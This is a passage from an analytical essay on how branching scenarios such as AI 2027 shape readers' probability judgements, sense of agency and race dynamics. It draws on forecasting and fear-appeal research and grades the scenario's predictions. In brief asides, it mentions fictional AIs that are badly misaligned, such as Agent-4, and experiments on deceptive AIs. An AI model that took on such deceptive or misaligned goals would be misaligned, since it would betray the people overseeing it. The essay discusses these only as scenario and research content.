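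Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) have stronger evidence in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* because they could check how each choice performed. Participants used a computer tool to recommend a way to manage a fishery, with several goals and a lot of uncertainty. The tool presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of possible conditions. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

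A strategy that does well in every plausible future is a good choice even for someone who can't say how likely each future is. This is close to what Wack wanted from scenarios at Shell. The strategy has a drawback when the worst case is very unlikely, because protecting against it usually means doing less well in the ordinary cases.

### When the probabilities add up to more than one

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who spent about two decades scoring experts' forecasts, reported much less encouraging results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the 1990s he ran scenario exercises on the futures of Canada, where Quebec might secede, and Japan. Participants worked through stories leading to different outcomes and gave each outcome a probability. The more they elaborated the possibilities, the more probability they gave them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes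 added up to more than one.

An invented example shows how this can harm a forecast. A forecaster first gives Canada a 75% chance of staying together and a 25% chance of breaking up. She then reads about three routes to a break-up, finds each fairly convincing and gives each 20%, but lowers her estimate for a united Canada only to 70%. Her total is now 130%. Dividing every figure by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% but doesn't undo the effect of the stories, since the chance of a break-up is now 46%, nearly twice her original estimate.

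Canada stayed together, so giving a break-up more probability made forecasts worse. Tetlock also found that the scenario exercises most hurt the forecasts of people he called foxes, who draw on many ideas instead of one big theory. Foxes were normally his best forecasters, but their willingness to see how things could turn out differently made them take too many of the stories seriously.

Stories can affect beliefs about the past in the same way. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow (2001) asked experts how likely peaceful and violent endings had been at different points in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Some experts first divided the violent endings into kinds, such as local and wider wars, or conventional and nuclear ones. This made them think violence had been more likely, and their probabilities for peace and violence could add up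 to more than one.

Experts who imagined in detail how the Cuban missile crisis could have ended differently came to see its outcome as less inevitable, though they had learned nothing new about how close the two sides had come to war. Their new view may be more accurate. People who know how a crisis ended tend to think it was bound to end that way, and imagining the alternatives may correct that, but nobody can rerun the crisis to check.

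### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for results like these in 1994. In their support theory, people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

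People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately, because the parts remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Psychologists call this effect subadditivity.

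Suppose a forecaster is considering three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and each has a support of 3 when she thinks about it in detail. She judges the first by comparing it with "anything else". That phrase covers the other two outcomes and should have a support of 6, but because it is vague, she gives it only 4. So she gives the first outcome a probability of 3 / (3 + 4), or 43%. If she judges the other two the same way, her probabilities add up to 129%.

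When there are only two outcomes, each is the alternative to the other. If each has a support of 3, each gets 3 / (3 + 3), or 50%, and the total is 100%. A reader who asks whether the world will follow the race ending or the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* can therefore give probabilities that add up to 100% while leaving out most possible futures, and she can't detect the omission by checking the total.

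A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed how easily people overlook what a diagram leaves out. The researchers showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the tree, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

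*AI 2027* has no branch for "all other problems". A reader might start by giving 15% to futures like the race ending, 10% to futures like the slowdown ending and 75% to everything else. If reading the two endings doubles her support for each and leaves her support for everything else unchanged, the ratio becomes 30 to 20 to 75. Even if she makes her probabilities add up to 100%, they will be 24%, 16% and 60%, so both endings will have gained at the expense of futures that nobody described to her.

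As with a single story, some of that increase may be justified. But good evidence for one ending would normally make some other future less likely, and she should be able to say which future and why.

### The pull towards equal weights

The list of options can also influence people who make sure their probabilities add up to 100%. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen asked people to divide probability among a set of events that covered every possibility. They found that people seem to start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one event into several therefore raises its total probability. This effect, which they called partition dependence, was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

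A simple formula for the effect is

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × belief,

where n is the number of options and w is the strength of the pull towards equal weights. The table applies this to the same reader, with w set at 0.5 for illustration. In the last column, someone has split "everything else" into four named possibilities, such as a long stall in AI progress or a war that cuts off the supply of chips.

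| | Her belief | With three options | With six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the race ending | 15% | 24% | 16% |
| Like the slowdown ending | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Everything else | 75% | 54% | 71% |

If the list has only the two endings, her beliefs give the race ending 60% and the slowdown ending 40%, but the pull towards equal weights moves her estimates to 55% and 45%. *AI 2027* presents the race ending as more likely, but a reader who sees one ending of each kind, each following a 6–4 vote, may well put the odds close to even.

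Writing more endings doesn't solve the problem, because readers may then be influenced by how many there are of each kind. The Centre for Future Generations has ten endings, two of which belong to Plateau, the scenario in which AI progress levels off. A reader who weighted all ten equally would give Plateau a 20% probability. A third Plateau ending would raise that to 3/11, or 27%, without any new evidence about AI.

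Making the probabilities add up to 100% fixes the incoherence caused by subadditivity, the bias that support theory describes. It doesn't fix partition dependence, which can distort probabilities that already add up to 100%. To detect partition dependence, a forecaster has to divide the future in at least two ways and see whether her probabilities change.

### More confidence and less accuracy

Scenarios don't always make people less confident. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave psychology students one or more scenarios and asked them to forecast things like Chicago's murder rate over about five decades. Phadnis and colleagues report that students who used scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group, the opposite of what Schoemaker's study suggested. The results may differ because Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew well.

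Studies of sales forecasting have also found that scenarios increase confidence. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes two of them. Schnaars and Topol (1987) asked people to predict sales from past figures, and gave some of them an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle scenario. The scenarios made people more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) asked for ranges instead of single numbers, and scenarios again increased confidence.

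Goodwin and colleagues then tested pairs of opposing scenarios, the closest design to pairing a race ending with a slowdown ending. They showed 68 business students the past sales of six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's sales and decide how many of each to make. A third of the students saw only the sales figures. The others also read two short scenarios for each product, one hopeful and one gloomy, in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the hopeful scenario described happy customers and good reviews, and the gloomy one described a dispute with a supplier.

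The researchers generated the figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units a week, so they knew 125 was the best forecast for every product.

| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of forecast from 125 | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected total sales from production decisions | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Students who read the scenarios made worse forecasts and worse production decisions than students who didn't. A standard forecasting program that used only the past figures missed by 10.7 units on average. The scenarios also didn't make students allow for more uncertainty. Nearly everyone, with or without scenarios, greatly underestimated how much sales would vary.

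The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and ignored the other, mistaking random rises and falls for the start of the hopeful or gloomy story. When the latest figure was 10 units above the product's average, it raised forecasts by about 11 units without scenarios and about 15 with them. The students still rated the scenarios as useful, with averages above 4 out of 5.

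Readers of *AI 2027* could mistakenly let the latest news decide which of its two endings they believe, in which case the endings wouldn't balance each other. After a week of news about failed talks between the United States and China, the race ending may seem to be coming true. A week of news about a safety agreement may do the same for the slowdown ending.

The experiment's design partly explains the size of the harm, though. The scenarios contained no information about the next week's sales, so any student who took them into account was bound to do worse. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier might be the best clue to future sales. The experiment shows that people can use a pair of scenarios badly, but it doesn't show that scenarios with useful information would do more harm than good.

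### Experts with real decisions to make

Most of these experiments used students, who may react differently from people with long experience of a problem. Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops with company executives, government planners and other experts on freight transport in the United States. The experts assessed real proposals for roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years, and the agencies that hosted the workshops planned to use their advice. Each expert studied one scenario in depth in the morning and heard about the others after lunch.

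Using several scenarios did not change the experts' overall confidence. At an ocean port, their average confidence in their recommendations was 81% both before and after, although 69% of the individual judgements changed. Some experts became more confident and others less, and these changes offset each other in the average.

The morning session had a clearer effect. Each expert studied a randomly assigned scenario, and experts tended to become more favourable to proposals that their group considered useful in that scenario. Of the changed judgements about these proposals, 63% were favourable, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. For proposals that the group considered wasteful, 69% of changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. This looks like the effect of a single story, though it may be partly circular, because the same experts had voted on which proposals were useful.

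At the port, experts changed 71% of their judgements overall but only 37% of those they had been completely certain about, so scenarios may have the least influence on the people who most need to reconsider.

The third workshop, at a federal agency, tested whether people came to prefer flexible plans. Before the exercise, the 27 experts chose the least flexible option, which was to commit money to specific projects, in 65% of their recommendations. Afterwards they chose it in 50%, and the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12% to 23%.

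This fits the fishery experiment but isn't conclusive. There was no control group, and the questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each option was. The statistical test also treated 351 recommendations from only 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Still, it is sensible to become less willing to commit to one project after hearing that the future could go several ways.

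### What the experiments measured

Many of these results conflict less than they seem, because researchers measured different things. Suppose an islander reads one story in which storms ruin the ferry business and another in which tourism doubles it. Both outcomes now seem more possible to her. If someone asks her for a range of passenger numbers in 2035, she will probably give a wider one than before, which Schoemaker would count as a success. If someone asks for the probability of each story, she may raise both without lowering the probability of any other outcome, which Tetlock would count as a failure. If she needs a boat, she may lease one instead of buying it, as the freight experts might have advised.

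The same change in her thinking can therefore look good or bad depending on the question. Whether it makes her forecasts more accurate depends on whether she had already allowed for storms and a tourist boom.

A newer experiment shows how much the wording of the question matters. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, showed 264 people with university degrees diagrams of the forces affecting COVID-19 deaths and house prices. The participants then gave a high and a low value for a date several months ahead. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and a third "surprising" ones. For house prices, the average gap between high and low was:

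- £66,000 to £85,000 for probable values, depending on how complex the diagram was;
- £83,000 to £100,000 for plausible values;
- £174,000 to £213,000 for surprising values.

Surprising values were also the furthest apart for COVID-19 deaths. "Plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "probable" for house prices and no clear difference for deaths, although scenario planners often ask for plausible futures because they expect the word to make people think more broadly than "probable" does. Diagrams with more causes and connections didn't widen the ranges, so adding detail to a scenario may not make readers allow for more uncertainty.

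People who have to give surprising values will naturally give more extreme ones, whether or not they think those values are likely. Derbyshire and colleagues measured the width of the ranges, but a wider range isn't always better. A range of £1 to £10 million would have contained the median house price but been useless to a buyer.

Dividing up time instead of outcomes can also widen ranges. In *Unpacking the Future* (Jain, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), people gave wider ranges for a distant date when they considered intermediate dates first. Forward simulation divides time in a similar way, but a scenario writer who picks a single event for each year never has to give a range.

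### How few studies checked the forecasts

Very little of this research compares forecasts with what later happened. Tetlock's exercises did, and they are the best evidence that working through several scenarios can make expert forecasts worse. In the baseball study, fans who considered a plausible rival moved the Phillies up in their predictions, and the Phillies won, but that is only one result. Goodwin and colleagues measured accuracy against numbers they had made up. The forecasts in Kuhn and Sniezek's study run to the 2040s, and the freight experts were judging investments over 30 years.

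A field study discussed by Phadnis and colleagues found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and made higher profits, but planning may not be the cause, since successful firms may simply have more time and money for it. When Phadnis and colleagues searched for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, they found only three, all with students. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science as illustrated*, also argued that the field needs many more experiments, and noted that there were at least 23 ways of creating scenarios. A result for one of them may not hold for the others.

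Rare events make the problem harder, because each one gives researchers little to check. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* reviewed expert judgement, statistical methods, prediction markets and scenario planning, and found serious problems with all four. Poor forecasts of unprecedented events therefore don't show that scenarios are better.

None of these experiments tested people who had read a branching scenario about AI. To study the effect of branching, researchers could randomly assign people to read the race ending, the slowdown ending, both or neither, then ask how likely each kind of future is, including those that neither ending describes. If people who read both endings give each a higher probability, they must either give less to the other futures or give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Asking people to forecast events due within a year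 or two would also show whether reading the endings had made them more accurate.

Until someone does this, the study of baseball fans is the most practical precedent. Fans who chose the second team themselves lost as much of their excess confidence in the Expos as those who explained a team the researchers had picked. A reader of *AI 2027* could do something similar by writing a page about a third future she finds believable, perhaps one in which Agent-4 turns out to be trustworthy or several companies remain equally advanced, and then dividing 100% among the three futures and "anything else".

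## What the endings tell readers about their power to choose

Two people could finish *AI 2027* and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, yet disagree about their own power to reduce it. One might write to her senator, while the other might decide that nothing he does will matter.

### A choice that belongs to ten people

A scenario with only the race ending might lead readers to think that the technology itself leads to extinction. In the slowdown ending, humanity survives from the same starting point, which suggests that the outcome isn't fixed and is worth trying to change. This is the main argument that a second ending gives readers a sense of agency.

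In the scenario, ten company leaders and officials make the choice in October 2027, so a reader outside that group may conclude that she has no part in it. To feel able to act, she has to believe both that slowing down would work, which psychologists call response efficacy, and that she could help bring it about, which they call self-efficacy. The slowdown ending encourages the first belief but does very little to encourage the second.

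People outside the committee affect the story for a while, since the leaked memo and the outcry over it lead to the vote. But this happens in both endings, so comparing them doesn't show what a voter, a journalist or an engineer at another company could have done differently.

Even the committee's freedom is limited. Its members can tell themselves that they have no choice because a rival is two months behind, and some readers will find this more convincing than the vote's implication that they do have one.

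In the example of the island with the ageing ferry, the islanders learn little about their own power from a story in which the council approves the bridge by one vote. They learn much more if the story divides instead at the council election, when forty of them are wondering whether to bother voting. A fork over the Californian AI safety bill in the early draft of *AI 2027* would similarly have given campaigners, voters and state legislators something to do.

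A scenario shouldn't suggest that people have influence they lack, though, because a sense of agency is useful to readers only if it is roughly accurate. If a few insiders will decide the outcome, a story in which everyone else can change it is a bad guide to action.

### Fear with and without a remedy

Health researchers have studied for decades when frightening people moves them to act. A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger and usually recommends a way to avoid it. According to one influential theory, a frightened person considers whether the recommended action would protect her. If she thinks it would, she tries to avoid the danger, and if not, she tries to calm her fear, perhaps by dismissing the message or avoiding the subject. Some versions of the theory predict that a frightening message with no remedy will backfire.

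*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments on 248 groups, totalling about 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the more frightening message scored higher than 61% of the comparison group.

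Frightening messages had an effect of 0.43 when they said that the remedy worked or that people could carry it out, and 0.21 when they said neither. Without that assurance they were less effective, but they didn't backfire. In the 21 groups that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. That is a reason to doubt that an ending in which everybody dies will move readers more than a milder disaster would.

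Bigsby and Albarracín's follow-up, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), used 158 comparisons and separated the two kinds of reassurance. It covered only intentions and behaviour.

| What the message told people | Effect with this statement | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows that slowing down can work, and that may be enough, since telling people that they were capable of acting seemed to add nothing. But about 80% of the comparisons concerned health, where the recommended action is usually something a person can do alone, such as getting a vaccine or using a condom. People may not need to be told that they can do these things, but they have much more reason to doubt that they can influence a secret committee.

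Messages about the environment are a closer match to these endings, since one person's behaviour hardly changes the danger. Bigsby and Albarracín found that such messages had an average effect of only 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues had found 0.24 for messages about the environment and society, but from so few studies that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.45. Messages that told people an action would be hard for them had an effect of 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero, but this is at most a hint because it rests on only ten comparisons.

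Another weakness of both reviews is that they mostly compare messages from different experiments, and those messages may differ in more than the reassurance they offer. Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that varied the two kinds of reassurance separately.

Changing what people intend is also easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

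### What short texts about AI have changed

Nobody seems to have tested *AI 2027* itself on readers. The nearest substitute is an experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). In it, 97 Americans read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which described it in human terms.

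The warnings changed people's views substantially in a single sitting, while describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. The questions covered whether humans might lose the ability to turn AI off and how far safety testing could prevent harm, but not whether readers felt they could do anything themselves.

Shorter texts have smaller effects. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had some people read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The first set of headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

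People still rated present harms, such as bias and misinformation, as more likely than extinction. In one experiment, the existential headlines seemed to lower the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, but this effect didn't appear in the next experiment. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. The responses would be much better evidence about agency, but the article reports effects only on beliefs about risk.

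A vivid future can also feel close without changing people's political attitudes. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested an AI tool that helps people simulate their own lives in a possible future. In two experiments, one about science funding and one about satellites, the simulation made the risk feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, but it changed attitudes less reliably. The risk felt closer even to people who felt they had little control over it.

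Some participants in the science-funding experiment accepted that patients might wait a long time to see a specialist, but didn't believe that funding cuts would be the cause. Similarly, a reader of *AI 2027* could believe in the catastrophe but doubt that the vote did much to cause it.

The evidence on support for government action is mixed. Menon and Zhang's survey found that telling people human-level AI was only a few years away barely increased their demand for new policies, according to UC Merced. In the pilot study *Effective AI Outreach*, 80% of people said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation after about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. But the pilot relied on people's own reports of how much their views had changed, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess the answer the researcher wants. Menon and Zhang's comparison between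 groups is more trustworthy, although the texts the groups read differed mainly in a date.

A trial could test whether choosing an ending affects how readers act afterwards. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative* describes a randomised trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking that vary how much control the reader has. Visitors to the *AI 2027* website already choose which ending to read first. Researchers could let some readers choose, assign an ending to the rest, and count how many in each group contact a politician.

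### The good ending that readers asked for

The slowdown ending comes with a warning that it is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that its authors don't endorse many of the actions in it. Readers can still easily take it for advice, because the committee slows down, humanity survives, and the scenario has no other example of success. Most people will also remember the plot better than a one-paragraph warning.

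One early reader, who had found both endings realistic, quoted the warning to the team and asked for a second good ending. It would make the same assumptions about alignment, but its politicians and executives would do things the team actually recommended. Another reader supported the request, saying that many people already feel hopeless and fatalistic about the state of the world and need a better future that they can help bring about.

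In reply, a member of the team outlined the longer pause that they had tried to write and abandoned as unrealistic. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop when they find that their AIs are badly misaligned. The two countries sign a treaty and enforce it by controlling computing power, and humans rather than AIs are in charge of the process. Researchers then take one to twenty years, or longer, to solve alignment. At the end, a large fraction of humanity has some power to vote on what the AI should value, perhaps by giving each person a share of the resources in space and letting people bargain.

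Ordinary people had a real say only in the ending that the team abandoned. This may accurately reflect how little power they will have, but it could also result from the method. The reader who made the request pointed out that big political changes sound unrealistic even when they are about to happen. He said people would have laughed at anyone who predicted that a Soviet leader would let the republics leave. A writer who includes only what feels plausible in advance will tend to leave out the moments when public pressure achieves something surprising.

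*AI 2040* eventually offered a path that the team recommends. Kokotajlo told Axios that the audience would probably not listen, but that it was still worth recommending what would be good. That is an honest view of the odds, but it won't do much to convince readers that they can affect the outcome.

### Whether race stories help to start a race

A scenario about a race could make a race more likely, which would do more harm than discouraging its readers. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) raised this concern in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, seven years before *AI 2027*. They distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one, and warned that developers might cut corners on safety and that conflict could become more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

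An invented example shows how the talk could have this effect. A government values the four possible outcomes like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 8 | 4 |

The government would most like both sides to slow down, but it fears being the only one that does. If it thinks the rival will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 8q + 4(1 − q). Slowing down is better only if q is above two-thirds. A story that lowers the government's estimate from 70% to 60% therefore changes its decision. The rival sees the government speed up and does the same, and each side takes the other's behaviour as proof that it was right to be suspicious.

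*AI 2027* could also make slowing down more attractive, because the race ending shows that the winner may die with everyone else. Suppose a government that believes this lowers the value of racing to 4 if the rival slows down and 1 if the rival races too. Slowing down is then better whenever q is above one-seventh, or about 14%. The same story can make a government more suspicious of its rival and much more willing to risk trusting it. Which effect is larger depends on whether officials remember the stolen AI or the extinction.

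Many race stories outside *AI 2027* offer no such reason to slow down. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said the greatest risk of AI is that China wins global dominance. In the example above, that story makes losing look worse without lowering the value of winning.

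The slowdown ending shares some of this weakness because it leads to an American victory. An American official could read it as a reason to race a little more carefully, and a Chinese official as a reason never to fall behind.

Critics have also argued that frightening stories make AI more attractive to governments. AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, originally a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, warns that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete to control it, and that such talk lets a small group of executives and technologists decide who counts as an expert. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a set of essays from a Cambridge University project in 2026. The contributors think the idea of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate,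 because it narrows the choices politicians consider.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, applied this objection to *AI 2027* soon after it came out in April 2025. She argued that the scenario made frightening outcomes more likely by making them seem unavoidable and obscuring the points at which people could act.

Kokotajlo and colleagues address the charge in a footnote. They say people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but that they are "emphatically" not doing this and hope the events in the scenario never happen. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects them of wanting a race, but it doesn't answer Huang, who objects to the story's effect. A newspaper that wrongly reports that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it, even if the editor hopes the bank survives.

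A better reply is that the race was already under way. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, and by 2025 companies and governments had many other reasons to compete. If people are going to race anyway, describing where the race could lead may be the best way to get them to stop. That depends on the description changing their minds, and there is very little evidence on whether it does.

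The most relevant experiment is the small pilot in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, which was meant to test the self-fulfilling prophecy. Some participants read about a Chinese AI breakthrough from the position of the American president. They gave a 19% chance to a robust pause by both countries within the next hundred years, compared with 13% for the other participants. Yet 38% of those who read the story, or about eight people, also authorised a military strike on China, which their advisers in the story had unanimously recommended without offering an alternative. People who read about a crisis can become more hopeful about cooperation in general and still choose force in that crisis, particularly if the story gives them only two options.

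### Four futures for South Africa

The Mont Fleur scenarios are the best-known attempt to influence a political choice with branching stories. In September 1991, as South Africa was negotiating an end to apartheid, a team that included former adversaries began writing stories about the country's next ten years. According to Reos Partners, a consultancy, the team met for three workshops, each lasting three days, at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town. The facilitator, Adam Kahane, had worked on scenarios at Shell, as Wack had.

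DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos* says that the team began with thirty stories, reduced them to nine and then settled on four. The four fit together as a tree with three forks:

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the government negotiate a settlement with the black majority? | *Ostrich*: the white minority government buries its head in the sand |
| Is the transition quick and decisive? | *Lame Duck*: a weak government tries to please everyone for years |
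| Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? | *Icarus*: a popular black government spends too much and the economy crashes |

If all three answers are yes, the result is *Flight of the Flamingos*, in which the country gradually builds democracy and shared growth. Reos Partners calls the other three stories "dark prophecies" of futures to avoid.

This design gives more people a choice than *AI 2027* does. The white government controls the first fork, negotiators on both sides control the second, and the next government controls the third. People from several of these groups wrote the stories, and writing a story may persuade people more than reading someone else's.

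The scenarios made no serious attempt at prediction, and Mind Tools notes that they had little research or quantitative analysis behind them. This lack of evidence matters less for stories meant to start an argument about what to do, but it leaves open whether the warning in *Icarus* was economically sound.

South Africa did reach a settlement, held its first democratic election in 1994 and then followed fairly cautious economic policies. By Kahane's account, the scenarios had some influence. He reports that President F. W. de Klerk responded to them by saying he was not an ostrich. Tito Mboweni, a team member who became central bank governor in 1999, assured bankers the country was not Icarus.

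These remarks are good evidence that the stories gave politicians a shared vocabulary, but much weaker evidence that the stories changed a decision. De Klerk had released Nelson Mandela and begun talks well before the first workshop, so the country was already moving away from *Ostrich*. The economic choice was more open in 1991, which makes *Icarus* the better test. But the new government also had to reassure foreign investors and lenders, and a central banker would have promised them caution even if the *Icarus* story had never been written.

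Kahane also has an interest in the workshops being seen as influential, because he ran them and later co-founded Reos Partners, which offers similar exercises to other countries. His testimony is still some evidence, because several members of the team later held high office, so the scenarios could plausibly have influenced policy. Better evidence would be a record from the time showing that an official favoured large spending plans, took part in the workshops and then changed position for the reasons given in the story.

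### Who read AI 2027, and what they did

Powerful people read *AI 2027*, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios. It also attracted wide attention among AI researchers and in the media. Lifland told Filan that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected and was mostly positive, even from some people who disagreed with the story.

None of this shows what readers concluded. Vance could have come away thinking that America should slow down, that it must stay ahead of China, or that the scenario was far-fetched. When *AI 2040* came out in July 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration had only just come round to the idea of AI safety. By then the administration had also seen more than a year of rapid AI progress, so it is unclear whether *AI 2027* contributed to the change.

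Lifland thinks many readers were right to become more open to AI advancing quickly. He also thinks people who enter AI safety because of *AI 2027* probably understand the danger better than those who come by other routes. Changing careers is a much stronger sign of agency than a download or a favourable comment. But he gave no figures, and some of these people might have joined the field anyway.

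He was disappointed by how little good work built on the scenario, considering how many people had read it. Anyone could act by writing an alternative future, even without a seat on the committee, but few readers entered the team's contest.

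## Checking a branching scenario against events

The events in *AI 2027* are dated, so every few months anyone can compare another part of the story with what has happened. By December 2026, about twenty months of the story were in the past and its branch point was ten months ahead.

A claim in the shared trajectory can be checked once its date has passed, but a claim in a branch can be checked only if the branch's condition is also met. In the example of the island with the ageing ferry, the shared trajectory has the engine fail in the winter of 2028, and by spring everybody knows whether it did. The ferry's last crossing in 2034 is predicted only in the branch where the council approves the bridge. If the council rejects the bridge, that prediction is neither right nor wrong.

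If a real committee votes to slow down in 2027 and humanity survives, nobody will be able to observe whether racing would have led to extinction, even though the importance of the vote depends on that claim. People can only look for indirect evidence, such as what happened in similar cases or how deceptive AIs behave in experiments.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for forecasts with stated probabilities is the Brier score. For each claim, you subtract 1 from the probability if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The average over all the claims is the forecaster's score. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and somebody who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

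| Invented claim | Stated probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine fails by the end of 2028 | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The council votes on a bridge in 2030 | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The council approves the bridge | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

The average is 0.18. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. If she believes that approval has a 70% chance, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says so, and 0.30 if she says 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

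A writer who puts the same three events into a story gives no probabilities, so readers must supply their own to score it. A critic who treats every sentence as certain would score the story at 0.33, which is worse than guessing. A more generous reader who gives each event a 60% probability would score it at 0.23, slightly better than guessing.

This affects the details of a story most. Lifland recalled giving Agent-4's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a real AI turns out to have different goals, a forecaster who had said 15% would score an excellent 0.02 on that claim, but the story would look wrong.

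### How wording and selection change the grade

Lifland acknowledged to Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thought specific ones were worth the risk. OpenAI made a vague claim in September 2026, when its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company reported that its agents finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because "can carry out" doesn't specify how often the system succeeds.

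*AI 2027* uses similar phrases, such as describing AI models in late 2025 as "frequently updated". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) counts this as correct because companies now release models more often. One reader took the phrase to mean daily or weekly retraining and gave the prediction a B or B-minus. The team also admits that its description of how companies write rules for their models was already true at publication, and claims like that raise the share of correct predictions without showing much foresight.

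The score also depends on how partial hits are counted. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

Even a prediction with an exact number can get very different grades depending on the starting score used. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2025 an AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best score was 74.5%. The *AI 2027* team measures progress from a starting score of 72%, so AI made 2.5 of the predicted 13 points of progress, or 19%. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at publication at about 64%. From that starting score, AI made 10.5 of 21 points, or 50%.

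### AI 2027's claims for 2025 and 2026

The team's grading and its later reassessment give this record for some of the main claims:

| Claim in the story | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 74.5%, rising to 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company has annual revenue of $18 billion | Late 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
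| American rivals three to nine months behind | Late 2025 | Zero to two months |
| China's best AI about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About four months on one index |
| China starts to nationalise AI research | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |

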